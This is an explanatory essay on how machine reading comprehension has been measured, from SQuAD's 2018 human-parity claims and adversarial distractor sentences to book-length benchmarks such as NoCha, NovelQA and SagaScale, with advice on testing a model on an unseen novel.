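The human score on exact match was 82.304%. Microsoft submitted a system on January 3 that scored 82.650%, and Alibaba submitted one on January 5 that scored 82.440%. Alibaba's result became final a day before Microsoft's, so Alibaba claimed to be first. In Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, Luo Si, the company's chief scientist for language processing, called the result "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension".

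The press mostly agreed, with headlines such as Bloomberg's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) and SiliconANGLE's *Thanks to Alibaba and Microsoft, AI can now beat humans at reading* (2018). In *Microsoft, Alibaba AI programs beat humans in a Stanford reading test*, Lee (2018) wrote, "The robots are coming," and listed chess, then Go, then basic reading.

Bloomberg also wrote that Alibaba's system had faced more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, most of which is training material. The test itself had 9,533 questions, according to *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018). The three percentages therefore work out to 7,846 exact matches for people, 7,859 for Alibaba and 7,879 for Microsoft, so Alibaba beat people by 13 questions and Microsoft beat them by 33. A fresh set of 9,533 similar questions could easily move any of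 these scores by 0.4 percentage points, which is more than either margin.

The human score was also much less precise than its three decimal places suggest. It came from single answers by workers whom SQuAD's builders told to aim for five questions every two minutes. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, two of whom had helped build SQuAD, wrote in June 2018 that this method probably underestimated human performance. *NewsQA* (2016), by another team, used a different method and reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD, compared with the 90.5% that SQuAD's builders had found. That gap of about ten points is far larger than Microsoft's lead over the human score, which was a third of a point.

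Exact match probably favored the machines too. People lost points mainly by starting or ending their answers in different places from other people, and a system trained on 87,599 examples can learn where workers' answers usually start and end. F1 penalizes these differences less, and the human F1 score was 91.221%. The companies based their claims on exact match, the only measure on which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang described systems as having passed people.

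The result was still a real advance. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported an F1 of 51.0% on SQuAD for their own system and 70.3% for a newer one, and they expected the remaining gap to the human score to be harder to close. They gave no date, so nobody can score the forecast, but systems had reached the human score on exact match by early 2018.

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang wrote that the systems were "still far from true language understanding". They argued that because every SQuAD question had an answer in the paragraph, a system needed only to pick the span that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the text supported it.

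### Did the systems read the passage?

They already had evidence for this. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. One paragraph said that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added an irrelevant sentence, "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV," and a leading system changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean.

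To make each sentence, a program changed the names, numbers and some other words in the question, invented a false answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Workers then fixed the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published systems from 75.4% to 36.4%. In an analysis of four of the systems, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this version of the test used whichever of up to five sentences did the most damage, which gave people several chances to make a mistake. With a single sentence chosen at random, people's scores dropped only to 89.2%, while the sixteen systems averaged about 47%.

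Jia and Liang then retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences. Its F1 on the original attack rose from 34.8% to 70.4%, but it scored only 39.2% when they put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph and used different false answers. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. They concluded that standard scores are too lenient on systems that rely on superficial cues.

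*How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) reports a simpler check on five benchmarks. Systems were trained with either the questions or the passages scrambled, so that only the other part carried any information. If the score stays about the same, the benchmark doesn't require the scrambled part.

Some benchmarks were poor tests of reading. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills a blank in the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, one system scored 52.5% with the passage and 55.7% without it. But on CNN, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 25.6% without the passage and 38.3% without the question. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 79.1% to 4.0% without the passage and 14.8% without the question. Kaushik and Lipton praised SQuAD as unusually carefully designed. Its format also helps explain the drop without the passage,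 because answers must be copied from the passage and the gibberish that replaced it doesn't contain them.

SQuAD thus passed this check although its systems had failed Jia and Liang's. The two results are compatible because a system that looks for the sentence most similar to the question needs both the question and the passage, but can still fail to rule out Jeff Dean as irrelevant.

The systems that showed these drops date from 2016 to 2018, and most were trained for a single benchmark, so the drops are very weak evidence about Claude Fable 5.2 or other models of December 2026. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (February 2025) studied how changes to a text affect machine reading more recently, but it also predates today's models. These experiments can't show how often an added sentence misleads them.

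The experiments would be easy to repeat on a current model, but the results would mean something different. SQuAD has been public since 2016 and its paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so a current model may well know that Elway was the quarterback without seeing any paragraph. In 2018, a high score without the passage pointed to clues in the wording of the questions. Today it could just as well come from general knowledge or from training on the test data. Similarly, a model that isn't fooled by the Jeff Dean sentence might be remembering the answer rather than reading the passage.

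### Making the questions harder

Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang's remedy was SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions whose answers aren't in the paragraph. Workers wrote them to look like the answerable ones and to have a plausible wrong answer in the text. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked to name the 1937 treaty, a system gets full marks for declining to answer and none for giving the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

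A system design that reached an F1 of 85.8% on SQuAD 1.1 got 66.3% on SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage doesn't answer. A program that always declined to answer would have got 48.9%. The new test is closer to what "reliably" requires in Marcus's milestone, because a model that describes a conversation missing from the novel is also giving an answer the text doesn't support. When Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions, they found that 7 had an answer.

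*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also requires more than copying a span. Its 96,000 questions, written by online workers, require a system to add, count or sort things mentioned in a paragraph. For example, a system might have to work out how many more goals one team scored than another from a match report that never gives the difference.

Each of these benchmarks looked hard when it came out:

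| Benchmark | Measure | Best system its builders tested | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (2016) | F1 | 51.0% | 86.8% |
| Story Cloze (2016) | Accuracy | 58.5% | 100% |
| RACE (2017) | Accuracy | 43% | 95% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (2018) | F1 | 66.3% | 89.5% |
| DROP (2019) | F1 | 47.0% | 96.4% |

Some of these gaps come from how the builders selected questions. Story Cloze kept only questions that people agreed on, which raised the human score. DROP's builders filtered out questions that an existing system could handle, which lowered the machine score. A forecaster who uses the initial gap between human and machine scores to judge how far machines are from reading will probably underestimate how fast they will progress.

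### What a reader of a story should know

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020), in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, objected to the practice of looking for harder questions. They compared it to training as a sprinter by copying any exercise in the gym that looks difficult. People who write questions also tend to skip what seems obvious to them, such as where the characters are standing, and a machine may get those details wrong.

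They proposed deciding first what a reader should know. For stories they drew on research into what people keep track of as they read, and arrived at four kinds of question:

- Where are the people and things, and how does that change?
- What happens, and in what order?
- How does one event physically lead to another?
- How do the characters' beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to what they do?

For Ruth's story, the four kinds of question would cover where the flowerpot stood on Friday and on Saturday, whether the father's warning came before it moved, how her sleeves could have got wet, and why she said she had been reading. Dunietz and colleagues treat a "why" question as a comparison. "Why did Ruth lie?" means why she lied rather than admitting where she had been, and a full answer links her action to the result she expected from each choice. In a pilot with five annotators and twelve stories,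 the annotators organized their answers differently but were surprisingly consistent about causes and motives, which is mildly encouraging for anyone writing an answer key about motives. The four kinds of question are meant as a minimum and leave out the story's message.

To test the idea, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions on two stories from RACE. In one story, a man offers to guide a driver, Mr. Green, to a hotel but tricks him into driving to the man's own house. They gave the questions to XLNet, one of the strongest language models of the time, which had scored about 82% on RACE's own questions. It scored 37% on the new ones, compared with 15% for random guessing and an average of 96% for two human readers.

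They also asked for each piece of information at least twice, in different words, and gave credit only if every answer was right. People's scores fell 3 points, to 93%, and XLNet's fell 17 points, to 20%. With only two stories, two readers and one model, this was weak evidence about machine reading even in 2020, and XLNet's score doesn't show how well the models of 2026 read. The method is still useful, because asking every question twice is an easy way to check whether a model's right answers are stable.

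## Tests on whole stories and books

A worker can read a Wikipedia paragraph and write five questions about it in a few minutes. A novel takes many hours to read, so good questions about novels are expensive, and builders of book-length benchmarks have saved money in different ways. Some had workers write questions from a plot summary. Others looked for people who had already read the book, or had a language model write the questions. How the questions were written affects the meaning of a score at least as much as the length of the text does.

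Length makes questions about a book harder to answer, since a system has to find the relevant passages among hundreds of pages. Some questions have no single relevant passage, because the answer depends on how a character behaves throughout the book. Even QuALITY's articles and stories, at several thousand words each, are much closer in length to a magazine feature than to a novel.

### Finding a planted sentence

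Suppose Ruth's story is the first scene of a 300-page novel. All spring she secretly rows to an island to see her grandmother, whom her father has forbidden her to visit. The grandmother's letters never invite her, but they always mention the weather on the lake. The father works out where Ruth goes, says nothing, and in the last chapter leaves the boathouse unlocked. The questions below are invented, but each follows the pattern of a real test.

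| Test | Question about Ruth's novel | What a system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack | A tester plants "The mayor's parrot is called Gladstone" on page 150. What is the parrot called? | Find one odd sentence |
| RULER | The tester plants sentences about five parrots. What are they all called? | Find several odd sentences |
| MRCR | The grandmother writes four letters about the weather. Copy out the third. | Tell similar passages apart and keep them in order |
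| NarrativeQA | Whom does Ruth visit on the island? | Find a main event of the plot |
| NovelQA | How many times does Ruth row to the island? | Collect facts from many chapters |
| NoCha | True or false: the father leaves the boathouse unlocked because he knows where Ruth goes. True or false: he leaves it unlocked because he has forgotten about the key. | Judge a motive from his behavior across the book |
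| Fiction.liveBench | At lunch in April, what does Ruth think her father knows? | Track what each character believes at a given moment |
| SagaScale | Why does the father forbid the visits? | Explain a plot point in a few words |

Needle-in-a-haystack, RULER and MRCR are retrieval tests. In the needle test, a word processor's search function could find the planted sentence, because "parrot" appears in both the sentence and the question. RULER plants several needles and adds other artificial tasks. MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) normally uses a long conversation instead of a book. A user has requested several pieces of writing on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce, say, the third. This is harder than finding the sentence about the parrot, but a program could copy the right letter without understanding that the grandmother is telling Ruth when it is safe to cross.

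In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) compared retrieval scores with scores on NoCha, their benchmark of claims about recent novels. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, had scored 100% on a plain needle test and averaged 89.6% across RULER's eight needle tasks. It scored 40.2% on NoCha, where guessing gets 25%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 94.4% on RULER as a whole and 48.1% on NoCha. The RULER figures for GPT-4 Turbo come from a slightly older version, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

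Models got only 59.8% right on average on NoCha claims that depend on just one or two sentences of the book. These claims resemble needle questions, but the relevant sentences sit among hundreds of others about the same people, so they don't stand out the way an unrelated, planted needle does.

Needles are also easy to find when they share words with the question. The NoLiMa test plants sentences that share no keywords with the question. To answer "Which character has been to Helsinki?", a model has to find a sentence that never mentions Helsinki and recognize what it implies. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 94.7% on this test with texts of 250 tokens but 45.6% with texts of 32,000 tokens, about a quarter of a novel. Newer models may do much better. The drop still supports the warning in *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia,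 2025) that models can accept long inputs without using them well.

### Questions written from a summary

Researchers at DeepMind released NarrativeQA in 2017, with about 47,000 questions on more than 1,500 books and film scripts that average roughly 60,000 words. The workers wrote their questions after reading only a plot summary, which made the benchmark affordable but limited what the questions could cover. A summary of Ruth's novel would mention the island and the grandmother, but probably not the ring of dust under the flowerpot.

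Systems answer NarrativeQA's questions in their own words, and a program counts how many words each answer shares with the reference answers. On one such measure, people scored about 57 out of 100, and the best of the original systems scored about 14 when working from the full text. The human score is a poor baseline because the people had read the summary rather than the book and, as on SQuAD, lost many of their points for wording. A system could therefore read as well as a person and still score far below 100, which makes it hard to tell from the score alone when NarrativeQA is saturated.

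Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, also started from summaries but had a language model write the questions. They collected 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The English ones average more than 250,000 tokens, about twice as long as a typical novel. They made the questions in four steps:

1. DeepSeek-R1 received part of the book's page on Wikipedia, or on the Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, along with matching passages from the book. It wrote questions and answers from these.
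2. GPT-4o searched the web to check each answer. Du and colleagues kept only the questions whose answers it confirmed.
3. They dropped questions on subjects that got very few search results compared with others about the same book.
4. Four leading models tried to answer the questions without the book. If any of them got a question right, Du and colleagues removed it.

The filter kept 1,124 of 11,584 questions, and its last step removed most of the others. It largely prevented models from answering from memory of the books, since no model scored above 11.7% on the remaining questions without the text. However, Du and colleagues had also removed interpretive passages from the encyclopedia pages before the first step, so a question about the father's irony would have been unlikely to be included.

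A second language model marks the answers, and its marks agreed closely with human ones on a sample of 100. With the whole book in the context window, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 79.6%, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%. Claude Opus 4 scored 13.9%, mainly because its window held 200,000 tokens and every book that didn't fit counted as a failure. When it could search the book for passages instead, it scored 64.8%. The full-text ranking therefore partly reflected window size, which matters less now that Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens.

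Du and colleagues don't give a human score for comparison. They checked 100 of the questions by hand and found 95 fully correct, so even a perfect reader might lose about five points to bad questions. This makes about 95% a practical maximum for forecasts of SagaScale scores.

### Questions from people who had read the book

Wang, Ning and colleagues built NovelQA from 89 English novels, many of them longer than 200,000 tokens. People wrote its 2,305 questions. Some can be answered from one passage (single-hop), some need several passages (multi-hop), and others are about small details. In the multiple-choice version, each question has four options.

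The most recent NovelQA scores known come from October 2025, when Pal and colleagues reported these results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Kind of question | Score | Share known, if the model guessed evenly at the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 90.1% | 87% |
| Detail | 84.1% | 79% |
| Multi-hop | 56.7% | 42% |

Many of the novels didn't fit in the model's context window, so Pal and colleagues cut them short and dropped the questions about the missing parts, which left 1,035. This made the test somewhat easier than one on whole novels, but the model still answered fewer than half of the multi-hop questions correctly.

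It is less clear what the multi-hop questions measure. Karpinska and colleagues objected that many of them only require adding things up, such as "How many times has Bran jumped off and ran?" A model that gets this wrong has missed something in the text, but it might still understand why Bran runs. They also pointed out that NovelQA's books are freely available online, so models have probably trained on them.

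They built NoCha to avoid both problems. They asked 23 people which novels from 2023 and 2024 they had already read, so nobody had to pay for the reading time. Each person wrote pairs of claims about those books, one true and one false, that differed in a single respect. The benchmark has 1,001 pairs on 67 books, four of which are classics. The books average 127,000 tokens and range from 49,000 to 336,000. About 30% of the pairs include one claim that a language model wrote.

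One pair on the NoCha website is about the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character called Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, and in the false claim she can. The reader who wrote the pair explained that the "key" is really a cure for a poison. A model that relied only on the fact that Nusis is an expert would probably pick the wrong claim.

The model sees the book and one claim at a time, and it gets credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. This rule prevents a model from scoring 50% by answering "true" to everything, as it could if each claim counted separately. Such a model scores 0% because it gets every false claim wrong. A model that flips a coin for each claim gets both right 25% of the time. Some of the weaker models scored far lower than that. Gemma-10M got 3.9%, so it must usually have given both claims the same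 answer or got both wrong.

GPT-4o had the best score in the original study, with 344 of 617 pairs correct (55.8%). If it could solve some pairs and guessed at random on the rest, it could solve about 41%. It attempted only 617 pairs because the longer books didn't fit in its context window. On the 354 pairs that all the leading models attempted, it scored 58.2%, and Claude 3 Opus came second with 50.8%.

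The human baseline of 97.4% is accuracy on single claims, while GPT-4o's 55.8% is the share of pairs in which it labeled both claims correctly. The human figure comes from readers of six of the books, who checked 152 claims and agreed with the official label on 148. GPT-4o got at most one claim right in each of the other 44.2% of pairs, so it labeled at most about 78% of single claims correctly (55.8 + 22.1). It therefore trailed people by at least 19 points on single claims. Subtracting one published score from the other gives a gap of almost 42 points, but that mixes the two measures.

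Readers classified 121 of the pairs by how much of the book a person needs to judge them. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4%, a longer passage was enough for 39.7%, and 47.9% depended on the book as a whole. Models averaged 41.6% on that last group. They also did worse on books with elaborate invented worlds, and their explanations were often wrong even when their labels were right. Labeling a pair correctly is therefore good evidence that a model noticed the difference between the two claims, but weaker evidence that it understood why the labels were right.

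Most of NoCha's data is private so that models can't train on it. NoCha's *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models* reports that the dataset grew by 164 pairs from 13 more books in November 2024.

The original 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, which is cheap for research but adds up for anyone who wants new books every few months. *CLIPPER* (2025) puts the cost of a machine-written claim at 5 cents, compared with $1.70 for a human-written one, and a manual check of 66 machine-written claims found 83.3% free of errors. One faulty claim in six is probably acceptable in training data, but for a benchmark, someone who knows the book would have to check every claim.

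### The same story at several lengths

A model may score low on a long book because the questions are hard or because the book is long. Fiction.liveBench separates these causes by asking models the same questions about each story at several lengths. It has 36 questions on 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where people write and discuss serial fiction. According to the research group Epoch AI, the versions of each story range from the original down to nearly the shortest text that still contains the key details.

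The question about what Ruth thinks her father knows might come with two pages of text in the shortest version of Ruth's novel and all 300 in the longest. If a model answers correctly from two pages but wrongly from 300, it can do the reasoning and fails because of the length. If it fails at both, the question itself was too hard. None of the other book tests described here makes this comparison so directly. The questions are also meant to be harder than needle questions, since they depend on characters' beliefs, the order of events and things the text only implies.

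Fiction.liveBench has only 36 questions, so each is worth almost three percentage points, and the order of the top few models may depend on a single story. Epoch AI's description also doesn't include a human score. A forecaster can use the benchmark to see how quickly a model's reading gets worse as texts get longer, but it is a bad choice for settling a forecasting question with a threshold such as 95%.

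### Is finding the passage the hard part?

Retrieval tests are too easy to show understanding, but retrieval from a real novel can be hard. The strongest evidence that it was still hard in 2026 comes from *Narrative World Model* (2026), which studies software that helps novelists keep track of their own books. The study used 176 questions about long fiction. When an ordinary search program picked the passages, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 17.6% correctly. When they received the chapter containing the answer, Opus got all 176 right and Gemini got 175.

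Opus's perfect score means little because Opus had also helped to vet the questions, but Gemini, which had not, scored almost the same. Nearly all of the difficulty of these questions therefore lay in finding the right chapter. A better search method that kept track of the story raised the two models' scores to 89.8% and 84.1%.

Du and colleagues found something similar with SagaScale. When a simple search supplied three short passages from the book, strong and weak models alike scored between 43.5% and 52.3%. When models could search repeatedly, scores ranged more widely, from 40.3% to 64.8%. The best models scored higher still when given the whole book.

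These results count against the view that models can find anything in a book without understanding any of it. But giving a model the right chapter works only when one chapter is enough to judge the claim, and nearly half of the claims in the NoCha sample depend on the whole book. In 2024, GPT-4o scored 51.0% on NoCha's shared pairs with 50 retrieved excerpts and 58.2% with the full text, so the full text helped a little. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a late-2026 model, and it would be one of the more useful experiments for forecasting Marcus's milestone.

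### Comparing summaries

Two studies from 2026 use summaries to test reading. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a novel a summary draws on. It uses 150 out-of-copyright novels, averaging 147,000 tokens, and the plot summaries that volunteers wrote for Wikipedia. Nine language models summarized the same novels, sometimes from the full text and sometimes from only the title and author. Another model matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described.

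Human summaries drew on all parts of a book fairly evenly, while most models' summaries drew more on the ending. On a scale from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end, the average sentence pointed to 0.54 in human summaries and 0.57 in those by GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference is small, about one chapter in a 32-chapter novel. The larger models also covered the books well. GPT 5.4 left out 17% of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 24%, compared with 22% for people and 43% for the small model Qwen 2.5.

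A summary that is closer to the human pattern is not necessarily better. When models had only the title, their summaries leaned toward the ending less and so looked more human on this measure. But about 23% of the sentences in those summaries matched no chapter, compared with about 6% when the models had the text. Some of the unmatched sentences were made up. Wikipedia's volunteers also follow the site's rules for plot summaries, and another group of readers might give the ending more space. The method used by Hicke and colleagues can therefore show how a model's reading differs from that of one group of people, but it has no passing score.

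The matching is also imperfect. On four novels for which two experts had matched summary sentences to chapters by hand, the model that Hicke and colleagues used for the whole collection got an F1 of 80%, and the best model they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 88%. This matching seems to be a fairly hard reading task in itself.

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether a model can spot a false statement in a summary. The model gets about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens of fiction and a summary of 900 to 1,500 words, and has to rate how faithful the summary is. Half of the 600 test summaries contain errors, such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an event that never happened. Some errors are mistakes that language models made on their own, and others are deliberate changes to human-written summaries.

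The main score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty summaries that the model catches and the share of sound ones that it accepts. A model that accepts every summary scores 50%. At 100,000 tokens, the best single model was DeepSeek-v4-flash with 83%. GPT-5.2 got 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 67%. There were only 100 summaries at that length, and the uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek-v4-flash (75% to 90%) and GPT-5.2 (65% to 82%) overlap.

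Two people who checked 204 of the summaries had an agreement of 0.902. That figure is only a rough human baseline, because they could see a faulty and a sound summary side by side, which is easier than judging one alone. The models sometimes made strange mistakes, such as flagging a sentence as false and then proposing a correction identical to the original, or treating a harmless change of wording as an error.

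Qwen3-8B, a small model, scored 48% at 100,000 tokens, and 76% after training on several thousand examples from the same benchmark. It may have learned to check summaries, but it may also have learned how the models that wrote the false versions tend to write. Something similar happened with the Story Cloze Test, where a simple program picked the right endings without seeing the stories. For a forecast, it would be safer to count only systems that weren't trained on examples from the benchmark.

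A high score is only indirect evidence of the reliability Marcus asked for, because a model that can spot something made up in another model's summary might still make things up itself.

### Aspects of narrative without a test

Together, these tests don't cover everything a reader does with a novel. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed 78 benchmarks for *NARRABENCH*. Only 39 had data that anyone could download, and only ten of those exactly fitted one of the fifty narrative tasks. They found 19 benchmarks that test the content of the story, five that test the order and manner of telling, five that test the setting in which somebody tells the story, and two that test the narrator's voice and viewpoint.

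The gaps are easier to see in Ruth's novel:

- *Events and their causes.* What chain of events leads the father to unlock the boathouse? Researchers have labeled events in many texts, but Hamilton and colleagues found no such collection ready for use as a benchmark.
- *Style.* What does the melting ice suggest about Ruth and her father? They found no test of figurative language, and none of allusion.
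- *Viewpoint.* Does the reader see the lunch through Ruth's eyes or her father's? The tests they found under this heading deal only with dialogue.
- *Revelation.* When does a reader first suspect that the father knows? They matched one benchmark to suspense, and none to curiosity or surprise.

Their list also has no test for conflict, which Marcus names in his milestone. All but two of the 39 benchmarks rely on each question having a single right answer, which works for a question about the parrot's name but not for one about the melting ice.

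The 2025 survey leaves out studies from 2026, and its open-data rule presumably excludes private tests such as NoCha, so the true coverage is probably somewhat above the 27% that Hamilton and colleagues estimated. Including these tests would not fill the gap in style or viewpoint, though, because the newer book tests also focus mostly on what happens and why.

### Choosing a test

NoCha's design comes closest to Marcus's sentence for a question about a new novel. It uses recent books and claims written by people who had read them, and many of the claims depend on the whole text. Its weakness is that the true-or-false format never requires a model to explain a motive in its own words. SagaScale requires short written answers, but many of its novels are old and famous. A forecaster who cares about invented events would need a count of them in the model's own answers, and none of these benchmarks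 provides one.

As of December 2026, no scores are known for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 on NarrativeQA, NovelQA, NoCha, Fiction.liveBench or SagaScale. The figures in the table are for older models, and the newest ones would probably score higher, in some cases much higher. GPT-4o's 55.8% on NoCha is more than two years old, so it isn't good evidence that AI can't read novels today.

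| Test | What it can settle | Last known result | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack, RULER, MRCR | Whether a model can find specified passages in a long text | 100% on a plain needle test (GPT-4 Turbo) and 94.4% on RULER (Gemini 1.5 Pro), both by 2024 | Plain needle tests are. RULER was close by 2024. |
| NarrativeQA | Whether short answers about the main plot resemble those of people who read a summary | About 14 out of 100 for the best original system on full texts, about 57 for people | Hard to tell, because the scoring penalizes correct answers in other words |
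| NovelQA | Whether a model can find and combine facts in well-known novels | 90.1% single-hop, 56.7% multi-hop (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025, shortened books) | Nearly, for single-hop questions. Multi-hop questions were not in 2025. |
| NoCha | Whether a model can tell true from false claims about recent novels | 55.8% of pairs (GPT-4o, 2024). People got 97.4% of single claims. | Not in 2024. Unknown for current models. |
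| Fiction.liveBench | Whether a model reads worse as the same story gets longer | None known for current models | Unknown, and too small to separate strong models |
| SagaScale | Whether a model can answer plot questions about very long novels | 79.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Not at its release in January 2026. The practical maximum is about 95%. |
| Attention Flows | Which parts of a novel a model's summary covers, compared with Wikipedia's | GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lean about one chapter in 32 further toward the ending | Doesn't apply, as there is no pass mark |
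| *LongNovel* | Whether a model can spot errors in a summary of up to 100,000 tokens of fiction | 83% balanced accuracy at the longest setting (DeepSeek-v4-flash, 2026) | No, for the models tested |

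## Testing a model on a book it has not seen

Most published scores on book-length benchmarks are for older models, so finding out whether a current model can read a given novel will probably require a new test. The steps are choosing the book, checking what the model already knows about it, writing questions, having people answer them too, grading all the answers blind, and applying a passing rule written down beforehand. Most of the problems come from the model's prior knowledge and from grading.

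### Books that models already know

Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023), in *Speak, Memory*, tested how much OpenAI's models had memorized of 571 works of fiction. From each book they took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names. They removed the name and asked the model to supply it. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, for example, the narrator curses someone for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview. The missing name is Kate, which a reader could not infer from the passage. One of the researchers got 0% right on the task, and answering "Mary" every time gets 0.6%. A model that does much better was almost certainly trained on the text.

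GPT-4 supplied the right name in 98% of passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% from the first Harry Potter novel and 62% from *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged about 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but about 3% on bestsellers and on Pulitzer nominees. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model may remember no sentences from a novel and still know its plot from reviews and study guides.

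Familiarity also helped GPT-4 guess a book's year of publication from a 250-word passage. Its guesses were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. But Chang and colleagues found that familiarity had no clear effect on its estimates of how much time passes in a scene. Testing on a famous book probably inflates scores most on questions that people have already answered in print.

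In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models had memorized books word for word. They moved through each of 200 books in small steps, gave a model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. Most of the 14 models had memorized little of most books. However, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost completely, and it reproduced nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from the book's first few words. This method requires the model's word probabilities, which companies don't always share, so the missing-name test is more practical for a closed model.

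Even a novel first published after the model's release isn't a completely safe test, because the model's training data may have included earlier books with the same characters or an excerpt that gives away part of the plot.

### Asking the questions without the book

The most direct check is to ask the model the test questions without the text. Du and colleagues did this for SagaScale and dropped every question that any of four models got right. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long case files, uses a more lenient filter. Three models try each question and may decline to answer, and the question fails only if at least two get it right. SagaScale's rule throws away some good questions because of lucky guesses, while RECON's can keep questions that one model can answer without the text.

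Either filter removes questions that the filtering models could answer without the text, so those models will score low without it. A later model may be able to answer more of the remaining questions, so SagaScale's low scores without the books are weak evidence of how that model would score. Evaluators therefore have to run the closed-book test on the model they are testing.

Suppose a model answers 24 of 60 questions about a novel correctly without the text, and 57 of 60, including those 24, with the text. Its overall score is 95%, but only the other 36 questions required the book, and it got 33 of those right, or 92%. Giving the questions to a person who hasn't read the book is also useful, because some answers are easy to guess.

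Questions about themes need this check at least as much as questions about plot. In *The Savage Detectives VI*, a teacher describes asking ChatGPT about Roberto Bolaño's novel without supplying the text. Its remarks on the novel's themes were good enough that the teacher would have welcomed them in class. But it said that one character made a visit he never made, and that another was last seen in Europe, when in the book it was Mexico City. This was one conversation with a free version of ChatGPT, but it shows how a model could use other people's criticism to pass a question about themes and still fail a simple one about where a character went.

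Asking for quotations also helps show whether a model used the text. In *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), a model without the book gave fully accurate quotations in none of 104 answers, and a model with the text did so in 53. An exact quotation from a new novel is good evidence that the model used the text, but a missing or inaccurate one proves little, since about half of the answers with the text also lacked fully accurate quotations.

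### What readers found in summaries of new novels

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) recruited 14 people who had already read novels from 2023 or 2024 for pleasure. Five models summarized 26 of these novels, which averaged 121,000 tokens, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers then marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and explained why. Each book took about 11 hours of work, and a reader received $200 for it.

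Readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 78% for both GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. Claude's summaries averaged about 23 claims, roughly two of which contained something wrong or unverifiable. Only five of the 130 summaries from all five models had no such claim.

The ranking partly reflects how much text each model received at once. Claude received up to 180,000 tokens, enough for most of the novels, and GPT-4 Turbo up to 100,000. The other three summarized pieces of about 2,000 tokens and merged the summaries, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they could read a whole book.

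Kim and colleagues analyzed 205 unfaithful claims. About 39% misdescribed a character or relationship, and 32% got an event wrong. One claim described a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the book. Half of the claims took indirect reasoning to refute, because no sentence in the book plainly contradicted them. Readers also complained that 52% of Claude's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's left out important information. A test that only checks whether claims are true would miss these omissions.

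### What writers found in summaries of their own stories

*Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on unpublished stories. Nine writers supplied 25 stories of up to 9,900 tokens and judged summaries of them by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers measured their perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With a smaller Llama model, the stories' perplexity ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, compared with 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*.

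| | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with full marks for faithfulness | 44% | 30% | 8% |
| Summaries with full marks for analysis of themes | 56% | 43% | 20% |

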